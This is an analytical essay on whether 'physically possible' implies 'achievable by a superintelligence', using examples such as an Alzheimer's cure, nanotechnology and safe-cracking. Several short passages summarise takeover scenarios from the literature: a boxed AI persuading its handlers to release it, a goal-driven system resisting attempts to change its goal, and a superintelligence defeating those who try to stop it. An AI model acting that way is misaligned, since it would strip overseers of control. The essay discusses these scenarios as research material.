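# Inferring what a superintelligence could do from what is possible

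## The argument and its premises

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, usually artificial, that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Nobody has one to test, so people very often infer what it could do from what is possible. For example, they argue that curing a given disease breaks no law of nature, that a sufficiently intelligent system would find whatever way there is to do it, and that a superintelligence could therefore do it. This step from "this outcome is possible" to "a superintelligence could bring it about" is the inference from possibility to capability.

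*What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* states the argument in nearly pure form. The article, from AISafety.info, a site where specialists and volunteers answer newcomers' questions about AI risk, says that a superintelligence could match and surpass anything people can imagine humanity achieving, and that the laws of physics are "the only hard limit" on it. It says even that limit is provisional. Extensive observations also supported Newtonian gravity, until it failed in some regimes and Einstein replaced it, so a superintelligence that found a similar gap in today's physics might do things that physicists now think impossible.

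The same writers are more careful elsewhere. AISafety.info's *How powerful would a superintelligence become?* lists some fundamental limits on its thinking: physical limits to computation, the inability to solve a large class of hard problems quickly (which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved), and ignorance of remote parts of the universe. AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit* denies that it could solve every problem. These limits are hard to reconcile with the claim that physics is "the only hard limit". A cap on computing speed is a physical limit, but a problem that is hard for mathematical reasons would be hard under any physics, and an agent that knows nothing about a distant galaxy is ignorant because of where it is. Part of the difficulty is that "superintelligence" has two quite different meanings.

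### Two definitions of superintelligence

The comparative definition measures the system against people. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom requires an intellect far better than the most gifted people at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He excludes the chess computer Deep Blue because it was good at only one thing. He also excludes corporations and the scientific community because they lack the integration of a single intellect and do many things worse than one person does, such as holding a conversation. His later book makes the same comparison. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, quotes its definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition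 doesn't specify how close the system comes to the best that any agent could do.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the limiting definition of superintelligence, which is something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or an arbitrarily large amount of compute, memory and bandwidth, that still has to obey physical law. This extreme definition is a good choice for showing limits, because anything shown to be impossible for such an agent is also impossible for a less intelligent one. But a task the limiting agent could do may be far beyond a system that is merely much smarter than humans.

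The limiting definition stipulates an agent with no limits except those of physics, so the inference that it can do whatever physics allows is nearly true by definition. It is only nearly true because the stipulation covers thinking, and an unlimited thinker could still lack the physical means to act. As Heninger and Johnson point out, unbounded cognitive ability does not imply unbounded skill in dealing with the world.

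On the comparative definition, the inference is a substantive claim that could easily be false. Chess shows why. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that DeepMind's AlphaZero needed less than a day of training to decisively beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program. The paper's author would bet his or her life savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together. But if AlphaZero played without its queen against an opponent of its own strength, it would almost certainly lose, even though many legal sequences of moves would end in its victory. A player can be far better than every human and still be unable to reach most of the results that the rules permit.

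Another way to make the inference true by definition is to build success into the meaning of "intelligence". Menezes defines intelligence as the ability to maximize some utility function, so that an intelligent agent perceives and affects its environment in ways that increase utility. Under this definition, a more intelligent agent gets more of what it aims at, and the inference needs no further argument. The open question is then whether a machine that people had built, and that beat them at every cognitive test they could set, would be intelligent in that sense. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, objects that he never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. Without such a definition, nobody can say how much intelligence a given outcome would require.

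Arguments about superintelligence often start from the comparative definition, which makes the system easier to believe in, but end by giving it the powers of the limiting one. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter by a sceptic, distinguishes the two. Its author grants that a maximally intelligent system might solve any soluble problem, but objects that nobody knows how to build one and that its calculations could take so long that an answer to climate change would arrive too late. The author argues that a system useful on human timescales would have to be more limited. Wulfsohn (2018), in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, describes a similar shift in his own thinking. He put the probability of an all-powerful machine well below half, yet it dominated his thinking and weaker outcomes felt unreal to him, partly because he could not rule out any of the scenario's key components.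 This is only one person's account, but it fits much of the discussion.

### Five premises

For a superintelligence in the comparative sense to bring an outcome about, five things have to be true.

1. Possibility: the outcome is possible, which at the least means that the laws of nature allow it.
2. Path: at least one sequence of steps leads to the outcome from the situation the agent is actually in.
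3. Search: the agent can find such a path among all the candidates, with the computation it has.
4. Evidence: the agent has, or can get, the data that distinguish a path that works from one that only looks as if it would.
5. Execution: the agent has, or can acquire, the means and the time to carry the path out against whatever opposes it.

If all five hold, the outcome is within the agent's capability, meaning that the agent can reliably bring it about by trying. Otherwise, the agent needs luck to succeed.

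A failure of search is easy to confuse with a lack of evidence. Suppose a spy intercepts a coded message long enough that only one key turns it into sense. The spy has all the information needed to read it, but the search fails because trying the keys would take longer than the sun will last. Now suppose the message is in plain language, but someone has torn off the last word and two different words would fit. The spy lacks evidence, and no amount of thinking will settle which word it was, so the spy has to find the missing scrap.

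Intelligence matters more for some of the premises than for others. It doesn't change what is possible. It helps most directly with search, but also with evidence, since a more intelligent agent designs better experiments, and with execution, since it may invent methods that need fewer resources or persuade people to lend it theirs. How much it helps with execution is disputed. According to AISafety.info, we can't know in advance what resources a superintelligence would control, because that depends on how people deal with it. At one extreme it is confined to a box and controls nothing, and at the other it runs a fully automated economy. Bostrom thinks that even a boxed system with only a text interface might persuade its handlers to let it out.

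Public arguments tend to stay on the first premise. A 2025 episode summary from the blog Astral Codex Ten puts the usual exchange briefly. Speculators imagine a system that crosses air gaps or builds nanomachines from simple components; sober people reply that such things might be physically impossible; the speculators answer that they only look impossible to someone too dumb to figure them out. Whoever wins that exchange has settled possibility and left the other four premises where they were. And the premises multiply. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five together would hold about 59 per cent of the time. (The path premise does ask for only one path, so an agent with a broad goal and many routes to it can afford to find most of them blocked.)

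Anyone who accepts the inference also has to accept its contrapositive: if a superintelligence cannot bring an outcome about, then the outcome is impossible.

None of the five premises is about whether a superintelligence would try to do what it could. Bostrom treats ability and motive as separate questions. He sees nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, or in one whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips and which resists every attempt to change that goal. The two could have exactly the same capabilities. An argument that a superintelligence will do something, good or bad, therefore needs a further premise about its goals. That premise needs different evidence, such as how the system's makers trained it and how it behaves when it has a choice. The fact that a system has never attempted something also doesn't show that it can't do it.

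### A cure for Alzheimer's disease

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks the reader to imagine curing Alzheimer's disease by regrowing a patient's lost neurons, and says that such scenarios become "realistic and imminent" once superintelligence guides our science. The example is useful because no law of physics obviously rules out the cure and nearly everybody would want it to succeed. The argument for it could still fail at any of the five premises.

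Whether Alzheimer's can be cured may depend on whether a cure must restore lost memories. Living tissue can grow neurons in enormous numbers, as every embryo does. But if a patient's memories lay in the connections among cells that have since died, and no recoverable trace survives anywhere, new neurons would give the patient a working brain without the old memories, and no treatment could restore them.

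There also has to be a path to the cure from the patient's current condition. Suppose the only treatment that works has to begin twenty years before the first symptoms. A cure would exist, and it would save people who are now in middle age, but it could not save someone already ill.

The search may be large. If the treatment turned out to be a combination of five interventions from a list of a thousand, there would be about eight trillion combinations to consider. A superintelligence would use an understanding of the disease to rule out nearly all of them at once instead of checking each one. One would expect it to be most impressive at this step, but how well it could narrow the search would depend on how well it understood the disease.

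That understanding needs evidence. Brains examined after death show protein deposits alongside the lost cells. The deposits might kill the cells, or some earlier process might cause both, and this evidence could fit either explanation. Finding out which is right may require intervening in living patients and waiting, and the disease is slow. A better mind would choose a more informative experiment and learn more from the result, but it could not know the result before anyone ran the experiment, unless existing data happened to contain the answer.

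The last step is execution, which requires somebody to manufacture the treatment, pay for it, get it past regulators and give it to patients who agree to take it. Bostrom concedes that systems just short of human-level general AI probably wouldn't cut death rates quickly, since many medical innovations must go through extensive clinical trials and then need more time to reach global scale. It isn't obvious how much of this delay a smarter system would remove. Trials are partly for finding out whether a drug works, and an agent with a very good model of the body might need fewer of them for that. But they are also needed to satisfy the law and convince doctors, and the agent's own confidence would do little to achieve either.

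### Who relies on the inference

Hopes for superintelligence depend on the inference at least as much as fears do. Bostrom writes in his earlier paper that it is hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, and he names disease, poverty and environmental destruction among the things it could eliminate with advanced nanotechnology. ("At least help" is a much weaker claim than "solve".) The physicist Max Tegmark told the Guardian, in an interview excerpted by MIT News, that if we can build and control superintelligence, we will quickly be limited by the laws of physics rather than by our own stupidity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for preparing early, and considers the objection that people need to work only on alignment now, because an aligned superintelligence could then solve everything else.

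Planned Obsolescence's *the costs of caution* makes a more modest version of the argument, that anyone who thinks we might cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a cure sooner with the help of advanced AI. This premise is stronger than bare possibility, because a person who expects human scientists to find a cure by 2200 already believes that a path exists and that humans can find and follow it. The only remaining question is how much faster the work could go.

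The inference can matter a great deal in practice. In the simplest model in his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares never launching superintelligence with launching it at once, at a risk x that everyone dies. He takes remaining life expectancy without it to be 40 years. With it, he assumes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or if the risk is below about 97 per cent. He also considers a gain of only 20 years, as might happen if ageing itself stayed untreated. Life expectancy with superintelligence would then be 60 years, and the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. In this model, the acceptable risk of extinction therefore depends heavily on what a superintelligence is assumed to be able to do for medicine.

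Bostrom's earlier paper warns that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival and would be "able to bring about almost any possible outcome", including the defeat of anyone who tried to stop it. Critics have focused on this part of his work. Davis (2015), in *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, reads Bostrom's later book as predicting an "almost omnipotent" machine, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* reconstructs the book's first proposition as the claim that a system with a large enough lead in intelligence will gain the technological advantage it needs for complete world domination.

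Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, defend the ending of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on its website, in "Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?" They admit that the exact technologies a superintelligence would develop are hard to predict, but think it is easier to predict that its technology would run close to the physical limits. They add that it doesn't matter how close. In "How smart could a superintelligence get?", also on the website, they argue that a strong advantage on one or two dimensions may be decisive, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, who came to dominate other peoples without any difference in brain size or design.

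If that is right, the fearful conclusion needs much less than the full inference. The five premises have to hold for one particular outcome, a cure for Alzheimer's, whereas a system trying to overpower people could use any route that worked. The hopeful case does have an advantage at the fifth premise, because hospitals, governments and patients would help carry out a cure, while a system trying to overpower people would have to expect resistance.

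## What "possible" can mean

People use "possible" in at least four senses, and an argument can start with one sense and end with another. Even so, people arguing about superintelligence usually treat possibility as the easy premise.

An outcome is logically possible if a description of it contains no contradiction. A spaceship that outruns light is logically possible, because a novelist can describe one consistently, but a round square is not. Physical possibility is narrower. An outcome is physically possible if it is compatible with the laws of nature, regardless of who acts or how long it takes. According to present physics, the spaceship is not. Feasibility is narrower still, because a feasible outcome must be reachable from a given starting point with given resources and time. Radio was physically possible in ancient Rome, since a crude receiver needs little more than copper wire, an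 earphone and a piece of galena, which the Romans mined for its lead. But it was not feasible, because nobody in Rome knew about electromagnetism and no workshop there could have produced a radio within a lifetime at any price.

An outcome is epistemically possible for someone if nothing they know rules it out, so epistemic possibility depends on the person as well as the outcome. For example, mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. As far as they know, it may be true or it may be false, but one of those is impossible in every other sense. An outcome can also be physically possible without being epistemically possible. A coin that landed heads could physically have landed tails, but anyone who saw it land can rule tails out.

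Suppose somebody claims that a superintelligence could build a machine the size of a virus that repairs cells from the inside. When a sceptic asks whether such a machine can exist, the claimant answers that nobody can show it can't. That is probably true, but it is a claim about what people know. Later the claimant says that the machine "violates no law of physics". This sounds like the same claim, but it is about nature, and supporting it would require checking a design against those laws. The claimant then concludes that a superintelligence would find the design, as if physics supported this, although nobody has done the check.

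The phrase "no known law forbids it" can mean that we know of no law against the thing or, more strongly, that the laws we know permit it, and the two are easy to confuse. In 1850 a physicist could have said in the weaker sense that nothing forbade travel faster than light, since Newton's mechanics has no top speed and a body pushed for long enough will pass any speed. The physicist would have been wrong, because relativity, which was still 55 years away, forbids it. Einstein's replacement of Newton, which AISafety.info offers as a reason to expect fewer limits, also ruled out something that physicists had thought possible.

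People also make the opposite mistake. Chris Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, reminds scientists that Lord Kelvin was wrong about heavier-than-air flight, and tells them to be slow to declare a technical proposal unworkable. That's fair, but a scientist who can't rule a proposal out should say only that, and imagining someone cleverer doesn't show that it can be done. A superintelligence would know more than we do, so fewer things would be epistemically possible for it. It would find ways to do some things that look impossible to us, and would presumably find that some things we hope for are impossible.

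### From possible to achievable

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch holds that only the laws of physics limit the human ability to transform nature. His example is a nuclear fusion reactor, which was beyond the technology of the day. But physicists were confident that no law forbade it, so building one could "only be a matter of knowing how". *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on his ideas, states the general principle, which Deutsch calls a momentous dichotomy: either the laws of nature forbid a physical transformation, or it is "achievable, given the right knowledge".

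*All Problems Are Solvable*, a note taken from Deutsch's conversation with the writer Sam Harris, sets out his argument that everything is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. Suppose people with complete knowledge still could not achieve something. Their failure would be a regularity of nature, and the laws of nature explain such regularities. So the laws would forbid it after all.

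The argument works only if what counts as "forbidden" depends on the starting point. Suppose someone burns the only copy of a letter. No law forbids the letter from existing, since it did exist. But some of the information needed to reconstruct it may have left the Earth as light from the fire, and nobody can overtake light. Deutsch can accept this, because his dichotomy is about transformations, and turning these ashes back into that letter may be a forbidden one. However, we then can't conclude that anyone can produce the letter just because no law forbids it. The same is true of the lost memories in the Alzheimer's example.

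A common objection is that the principle is a tautology: if we know how to solve a problem, then we know how to solve it. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises this and answers that Deutsch's real claim is about barriers, namely that nothing stands in the way of acquiring the knowledge. The answer does rescue the principle from triviality. But it also moves all the weight onto a claim that the dichotomy doesn't support. That there is some knowledge with which a person could do a thing doesn't show that anyone can get it. The spy in the first section could read the coded message at once, given the right key, and still could not find the key in time. (A defender of Deutsch might say that the spy should look for a weakness in the cipher. Perhaps so, but then somebody has to check whether this cipher has one.)

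The essay also reports Deutsch's caveat that success isn't guaranteed. His principle doesn't specify who acquires the knowledge, how long they take or what they spend. It is also about people, which makes it harder to use in arguments about superintelligence. If Deutsch is right, people can already achieve everything the laws of nature permit, given the right knowledge, yet they still have no cure for Alzheimer's disease. A superintelligence might acquire knowledge much faster than people do, but what matters is how much faster, and the principle provides no way to estimate that.

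Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposes a more guarded claim, the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ..." will be obtained.

Most of those words restrict the claim. It covers only important basic capabilities, such as sending a message across an ocean in under a second. People can do that with a cable, a radio or a satellite, so the failure of one technology wouldn't refute the conjecture. By "possible" Bostrom means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He says the conjecture could be false, either because some possible technology is so difficult that even an indefinitely prolonged effort would never reach it, or because people could develop a technology but never do, even though research continues elsewhere. He adds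 that obtaining a capability doesn't imply using it.

Bostrom believes something like this because he thinks neglected capabilities tend to become easy. Either people reach them by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding make the direct route achievable with very little effort. He pictures research as sand poured into a large, finite box of all the obtainable capabilities. Where the sand lands decides which piles grow first, but continued pouring eventually fills the whole box. The picture is helpful but rather generous to his claim, because sand slides into gaps by itself and the box has no sealed compartments. Some capabilities might be useless until the last of a thousand separate discoveries is in place, or might need instruments that no other field would ever have a reason to build. Research could then continue indefinitely without reaching them. Bostrom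 allows that a reader might accept the general idea and look for exceptions, and capabilities like these would be good places to look.

The restrictions are easy to drop. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, first used Bostrom's wording, but its editors later changed it to cover "all possible technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics". This much bolder claim is very probably false, because it includes every possible machine, even pointless ones that nobody will ever build. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who did much to popularise nanotechnology, writes more cautiously in *Drexler's Law* that physical technology "evolves toward limits set by physical law", which allows it to stop well short of them.

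Like Deutsch's principle, Bostrom's completion conjecture gives no date. It is about a whole civilisation working for as long as it takes, so it gives no reason to think that any one agent will achieve the same. People sometimes respond by adding that a superintelligence would do the work faster. Suppose it did research, including experiments, a thousand times faster than humanity. A capability that would take humanity ten thousand years would then take ten, but one that would take humanity ten million years would still take ten thousand. The conjecture would be true in both cases, but only the first would be much use to an argument about what a superintelligence could do after we build it.

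### How people show that something is physically possible

It's easier to show that something is impossible than to show that it's possible. A single law can rule out a whole class of devices, so nobody needs to see the blueprint of a perpetual motion machine to know that it won't run. To show that a machine is possible, we have to show that some arrangement of matter satisfies every law at once, which is hard when nobody has described the machine in detail. The physicist Richard Feynman hedged his claims about what is possible in the 1959 talk that people often treat as the start of nanotechnology. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with Uncertainty*, quote him as saying that the principles of physics "do not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom". He qualified this with "as far as I can see", and included "I think" in his next claim, that a physicist could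 in principle synthesise any substance a chemist wrote down.

The most convincing evidence that something is possible is an instance of it. A flying goose, for example, shows that the laws of nature allow heavier-than-air flight. An instance is one kind of existence proof, which is a demonstration that something is possible. Another kind is a mathematical proof that shows an example must exist without producing one.

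An existing example proves only that things of its kind are possible. A goose shows that an animal weighing a few kilograms can fly by flapping its wings, but not that a machine can carry a person on rigid wings with an engine. To infer the second from the first, people needed a theory of lift that applied to both, and then gliders to test the theory at human scale. The Sun proves that fusion releases energy, but its gravity holds its fuel together, and no power station can copy that. A human brain proves that about 20 watts can run a human intellect. It doesn't prove that anything could be far more intelligent, so the case for superintelligence needs further arguments about speed, size and copying.

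This matters most for nanotechnology, because so many scenarios about superintelligence depend on it. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones accepts that cells contain sophisticated machines that build molecules with great precision, process information and convert energy, and so that fully functional machines at this scale are possible in principle. The usual example is the ribosome, which links amino acids into proteins. Drexler's best-known proposal is for different machinery, made of diamond-like solids, that works like ordinary mechanical engineering shrunk to the scale of molecules. A commenter on the forum thread *the hard limits of hard nanotech* points out that Drexler's book *Nanosystems* is mainly about capabilities that biology does not already have.

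The ribosome works in water, where random thermal motion carries parts to it and turns them in every direction until one fits. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), acknowledge that a dry factory would have to do these jobs mechanically, which would take considerable complexity. So the ribosome is good evidence for molecular assembly in water and much weaker evidence for the dry diamond version.

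For things with no example in nature, Drexler proposes a method he calls exploratory engineering, or theoretical applied science. In an account quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he says the method resembles the first stage of ordinary design, but its purpose is to find out what future tools could make. His example is the large rocket. Early in the twentieth century, physicists understood rocket propulsion well, but the engineering and metalworking needed to build a big aerospace vehicle did not yet exist.

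The physics in question fits on one line. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that a rocket's gain in speed is

Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁),

where v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass of the rocket when the engine starts and m₁ its mass when the fuel runs out. Reaching orbit takes a Δv of roughly 9.4 kilometres per second, once losses to gravity and air are counted. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4. The ratio m₀/m₁ therefore has to be about 8.5, so some 88 per cent of the rocket has to be propellant. That leaves very little for the tanks, the engine and the passengers. If the rocket has two stages and drops the first when it is empty, each stage needs a ratio of only about 2.9. An engineer with tables of the strength of metals could go on to ask whether tanks that light would hold, and could reach a fairly confident yes decades before anyone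 was able to build the vehicle.

This kind of work gives a lower bound on what future technology could do. Real engineers may well do better with materials or methods that the designer never considered. The bound is trustworthy only if the design is conservative. Phoenix, an advocate of molecular manufacturing, quotes Drexler's rules in an appendix to *Nanosystems*. Drexler excludes anything that would violate the second law of thermodynamics or need materials stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models. He aims to find "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". Nick Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, adds that the method needs mature physics. Wormholes don't qualify because the theory behind them is too new, and a breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting doesn't qualify because it would depend on science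 that nobody has done yet.

Many claims about superintelligence would fail Szabo's test. For example, the claim that it would discover and use new physics is a prediction about what science will find, and no design can support it.

Exploratory engineering is weakest where the design is incomplete. Jones finds no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and says that its proposals don't obviously break physical laws. But he objects that many vital components remain "black boxes", and that strong surface forces and thermal jostling could cause more trouble at this scale than proponents expect. Phoenix argues that scientists should either find a specific error or say that they don't know. But a component that hasn't been designed can't contain a specific error, so the failure to find one leaves the machine only epistemically possible. Using the machine to set a lower bound would require designing the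 missing components.

The method also favours machines whose behaviour engineers can calculate. Dupuy and Grinbaum recall the mathematician John von Neumann's conjecture that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a thing's structure is simpler to describe than its behaviour. The designer of such a thing would have to build it to find out how it behaves. Exploratory engineers avoid this problem by choosing stiff, regular parts. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Drexler describes a gradient from "soft" nanotechnology, which is hard to design but relatively easy to make, to "hard" nanotechnology, which is simple to design but which nobody can yet make. The designs that are easiest to prove possible may therefore be among the hardest to build.

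Drexler says in the same notes that assemblers, his molecular construction machines, "will not be able to build everything that could exist". His early book *Engines of Creation* tried to identify what could be made by starting with today's tools and using each generation of manufacturing systems to build the next. That is a smaller set than everything the laws of nature allow, and it is more relevant to an argument about capability. The method also doesn't provide a timetable. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, agrees that physical law allows full nanotechnology, but notes that Drexler's conclusions would be equally consistent with a few more centuries of steady progress or with millennia of slow progress. Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* quotes Drexler himself as saying that the time required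 to get there "is unknown".

### Five cases

The senses of "possible" are easiest to distinguish when something is possible in one sense but not in another. Powered flight, for example, was physically possible long before the Wright brothers achieved it in 1903. They could build a working aeroplane because, over the preceding decades, people had learned more about wings and control, and engines had become light enough.

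A superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure is the case that most resembles arguments about superintelligence. Superconductors carry current without resistance. No known law forbids one at room temperature, and some hydrogen-rich compounds superconduct at around −20 °C, but only at more than a million times atmospheric pressure. At ordinary pressure, the best confirmed materials still need cooling to well below −100 °C. In 2023 a group in South Korea announced that a compound called LK-99 superconducted at room temperature and ordinary pressure, but other laboratories made it and found that it didn't. No such claim has yet passed independent replication. Nobody knows whether any arrangement of atoms would work, and if none would, a superintelligence couldn't find one either.

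Experts still disagree about the molecular assembler. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked into the technology briefly and found little consensus about whether it is feasible, how anyone would develop it, or when, if ever.

| Case | Logically possible? | Physically possible? | Epistemically possible? | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual motion machine | Yes | No: it would break the laws of thermodynamics | Barely: those laws would have to be wrong | No |
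| Faster-than-light signalling | Yes | No, if relativity holds and effects never precede their causes | Barely: present physics would have to be wrong or incomplete | No |
| Powered flight with a pilot, as seen in 1900 | Yes | Yes, as it always had been | Yes, though eminent people doubted it | Yes, within three years; a century earlier, no |
| Superconductor at room temperature and ambient pressure | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | Unknown: no known law against it and no confirmed instance | Yes, and so is its impossibility | Unknown |
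| Diamond-based molecular assembler | Yes | Perhaps: no obvious violation of physical law, but parts of the design are missing | Yes | Not with present tools; later, disputed |

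## Why possible does not yet mean able

Suppose a safe has a million combinations, and its owner chose the only one that opens it by a fair random draw. An agent gets three tries, can do nothing except dial, and knows nothing else about the safe. Success is possible in several senses. No law of nature forbids it, dialling takes a few seconds, and the agent can't rule it out. Even a child could dial the right combination, but a superintelligence would have the same chance of doing so as the child, three in a million.

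The first try succeeds with probability 1/1,000,000. If it fails, the 999,999 remaining combinations are still equally likely, so the second try adds 999,999/1,000,000 × 1/999,999, which is another 1/1,000,000. The third try adds the same again. It makes no difference which combinations the agent picks, or whether it waits for one result before choosing the next, because a failure rules out only the combination that failed. Three in a million is therefore the ceiling for this task, meaning the best performance that any agent could reach, however intelligent. An agent that dials the same combination twice does worse.

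Few real safes are like this. At Los Alamos during the Second World War, Feynman opened his colleagues' safes for fun. Their locks took three numbers from 0 to 99, which makes a million combinations, but he found that a number that was off by up to two in either direction would still work. That left only 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations to try. If he could fiddle with a lock while the safe stood open, he could learn two of the three numbers, which left at most 20 combinations. Another physicist had set his safes to 27-18-28, from the constant e = 2.71828…, and Feynman opened them by working out what number a physicist would choose.

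Intelligence helps once the lock or its owner provides clues to the combination, and a superintelligence would presumably notice clues that Feynman would have missed. How much it gains depends on what those clues reveal. If the owner chose the combination at random, understanding the owner's psychology won't help, but listening to the wheels might.

### Knowing that there is a way

The agent at the bare safe knows that some combination opens it, but there is no combination that the agent knows will open it. The two claims differ only in the order of their parts. If K stands for "the agent knows that" and ∃c for "there is a combination c such that", they are

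K ∃c (c opens the safe)

∃c K (c opens the safe).

Anyone who knows which combination works also knows that one does, but someone can know that one works without knowing which. For that person, the probability that some combination works is 1, while the probability that any particular one works is at most one in a million. Someone who argues that a superintelligence could do something because it is possible has shown, at best, that some course of action would work.

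Logicians have made the difference precise for games in which players can't see everything. They use tools such as alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what agents can bring about by choosing strategies, whatever everyone else does. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) gives the usual definition of a strategy for an agent with imperfect information. Such a strategy, called uniform, assigns an available action to every possible state, and it must assign the same action to any two states the agent can't tell apart.

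The smallest interesting safe has two possible combinations, 0 and 1, and allows one try. This gives two states, which the agent can't tell apart, and four strategies.

| Strategy | If the combination is 0 | If the combination is 1 | Uniform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dial 0 | Opens | Stays shut | Yes |
| Always dial 1 | Stays shut | Opens | Yes |
| Dial the right number | Opens | Opens | No |
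| Dial the wrong number | Stays shut | Stays shut | No |

"Dial the right number" always works, but the uniformity rule excludes it because the agent can't follow it. The rule alone isn't enough, though. If the combination is 0, then "always dial 0" is a uniform strategy that would open the safe. The agent even knows that some uniform strategy would open it, because one would in either state, but it has no single uniform strategy that works in both. *Constructive knowledge* (2007), by Wojciech Jamroga and Thomas Ågotnes, develops a logic that can express this stronger condition. An agent has constructive knowledge of how to open the safe if there is a particular strategy that it knows will succeed, much as a constructive proof produces an example instead of only showing that one exists.

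This captures a lack of evidence very well, but it misses cases where the agent has enough evidence but can't find the answer. A strategy in these logics can be any function from what the agent observes to what it does, however long the function would take to compute. The spy in the first section had a coded message with only one sensible reading, so some function maps the message to that reading, and the spy counts as able to read it. An account of ability therefore also has to cover whether the agent could work out which action its strategy prescribes.

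### Ability and trying

Philosophers have found the same gap between possibility and ability in the ordinary word "can". A standard view treats ability as a kind of possibility, so that a person can do something if doing it is compatible with the relevant facts, such as their build and surroundings. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, object with the case of Susie, a small child whose throws hardly ever reach the dartboard. Her hitting the bullseye on the next throw is compatible with all those facts, but few people would say she is able to hit it.

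Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, argues that ability breaks two formal rules that possibility follows. First, whatever happens is possible, but a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once has not shown an ability to hit it. Second, if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. Ability doesn't seem to follow this rule. Someone given a shuffled, face-down pack can draw a card that is red or black, but it doesn't seem to follow that they can draw a red card, or that they can draw a black one.

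Another approach, the conditional analysis, ties ability to trying. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* states it, a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. This gives a sensible answer about the safe, since an agent that tried to open it would almost certainly fail. But the analysis has well-known counterexamples in both directions. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined having a pathological aversion to red sugar balls, perhaps because they reminded him of blood. If he chose to take one, he would succeed, yet his aversion makes him unable to touch them. In the other direction, a good golfer who tries to make an easy putt and misses presumably had the ability to make it.

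One reply to the golfer's case is to distinguish general from specific ability. The encyclopedia's example is a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racket. She has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to serve now. Similarly, the golfer who misses keeps a general ability to sink such putts. The distinction is also necessary in arguments about superintelligence. A system with no laboratory might have a general ability to design and run experiments but be unable to run one today. An outcome that depends on an experiment today would then fail at the fifth premise, execution.

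Mandelkern and his co-authors also analyze ability in terms of trying, but the action the agent tries can differ from the thing it is able to do. On their act conditional analysis, an agent can do something if there is some "practically available" action such that the agent would do the thing if it tried that action. Usually an action is practically available only if the agent could reasonably settle on it, which requires knowing that the action is a way to reach the goal.

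Their main example, which comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is very similar to the safe. Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and she doesn't know which. To make the stakes clearer, they move her to a falling aeroplane where one button turns on the autopilot and the other ninety-nine ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, and Lizzie answers "I can!" The crew are right to be angry when they find out that she doesn't know which button to press, even though she can press any of the buttons.

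Yet a bystander who knows the answer might say that Lizzie can win the prize and "just has to push the seventh button". Mandelkern and colleagues accept this as an objective reading of "can", which takes all the facts into account, whereas the subjective reading takes into account only those the agent knows. The objective reading explains much of the appeal of inferring capability from possibility. If Goldbach's conjecture has a proof short enough to type, then on this reading anyone who can type can prove it, because some sequence of keystrokes would do it. When people say that a superintelligence could find a cure, they mean something much stronger than this, but an argument from possibility alone supports only the objective claim.

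The paper contains a small version of the inference. Someone says that Lizzie can't win. Sally replies that Lizzie can push the first button, and the second, and so on, and that one of them wins, so Lizzie can push the winning button and therefore can win. Mandelkern and his co-authors regard this argument as valid and think a listener might reasonably concede. In their view, naming the buttons changes which actions count as available. They may be right about English, but Sally's argument doesn't add to what Lizzie knows about the buttons.

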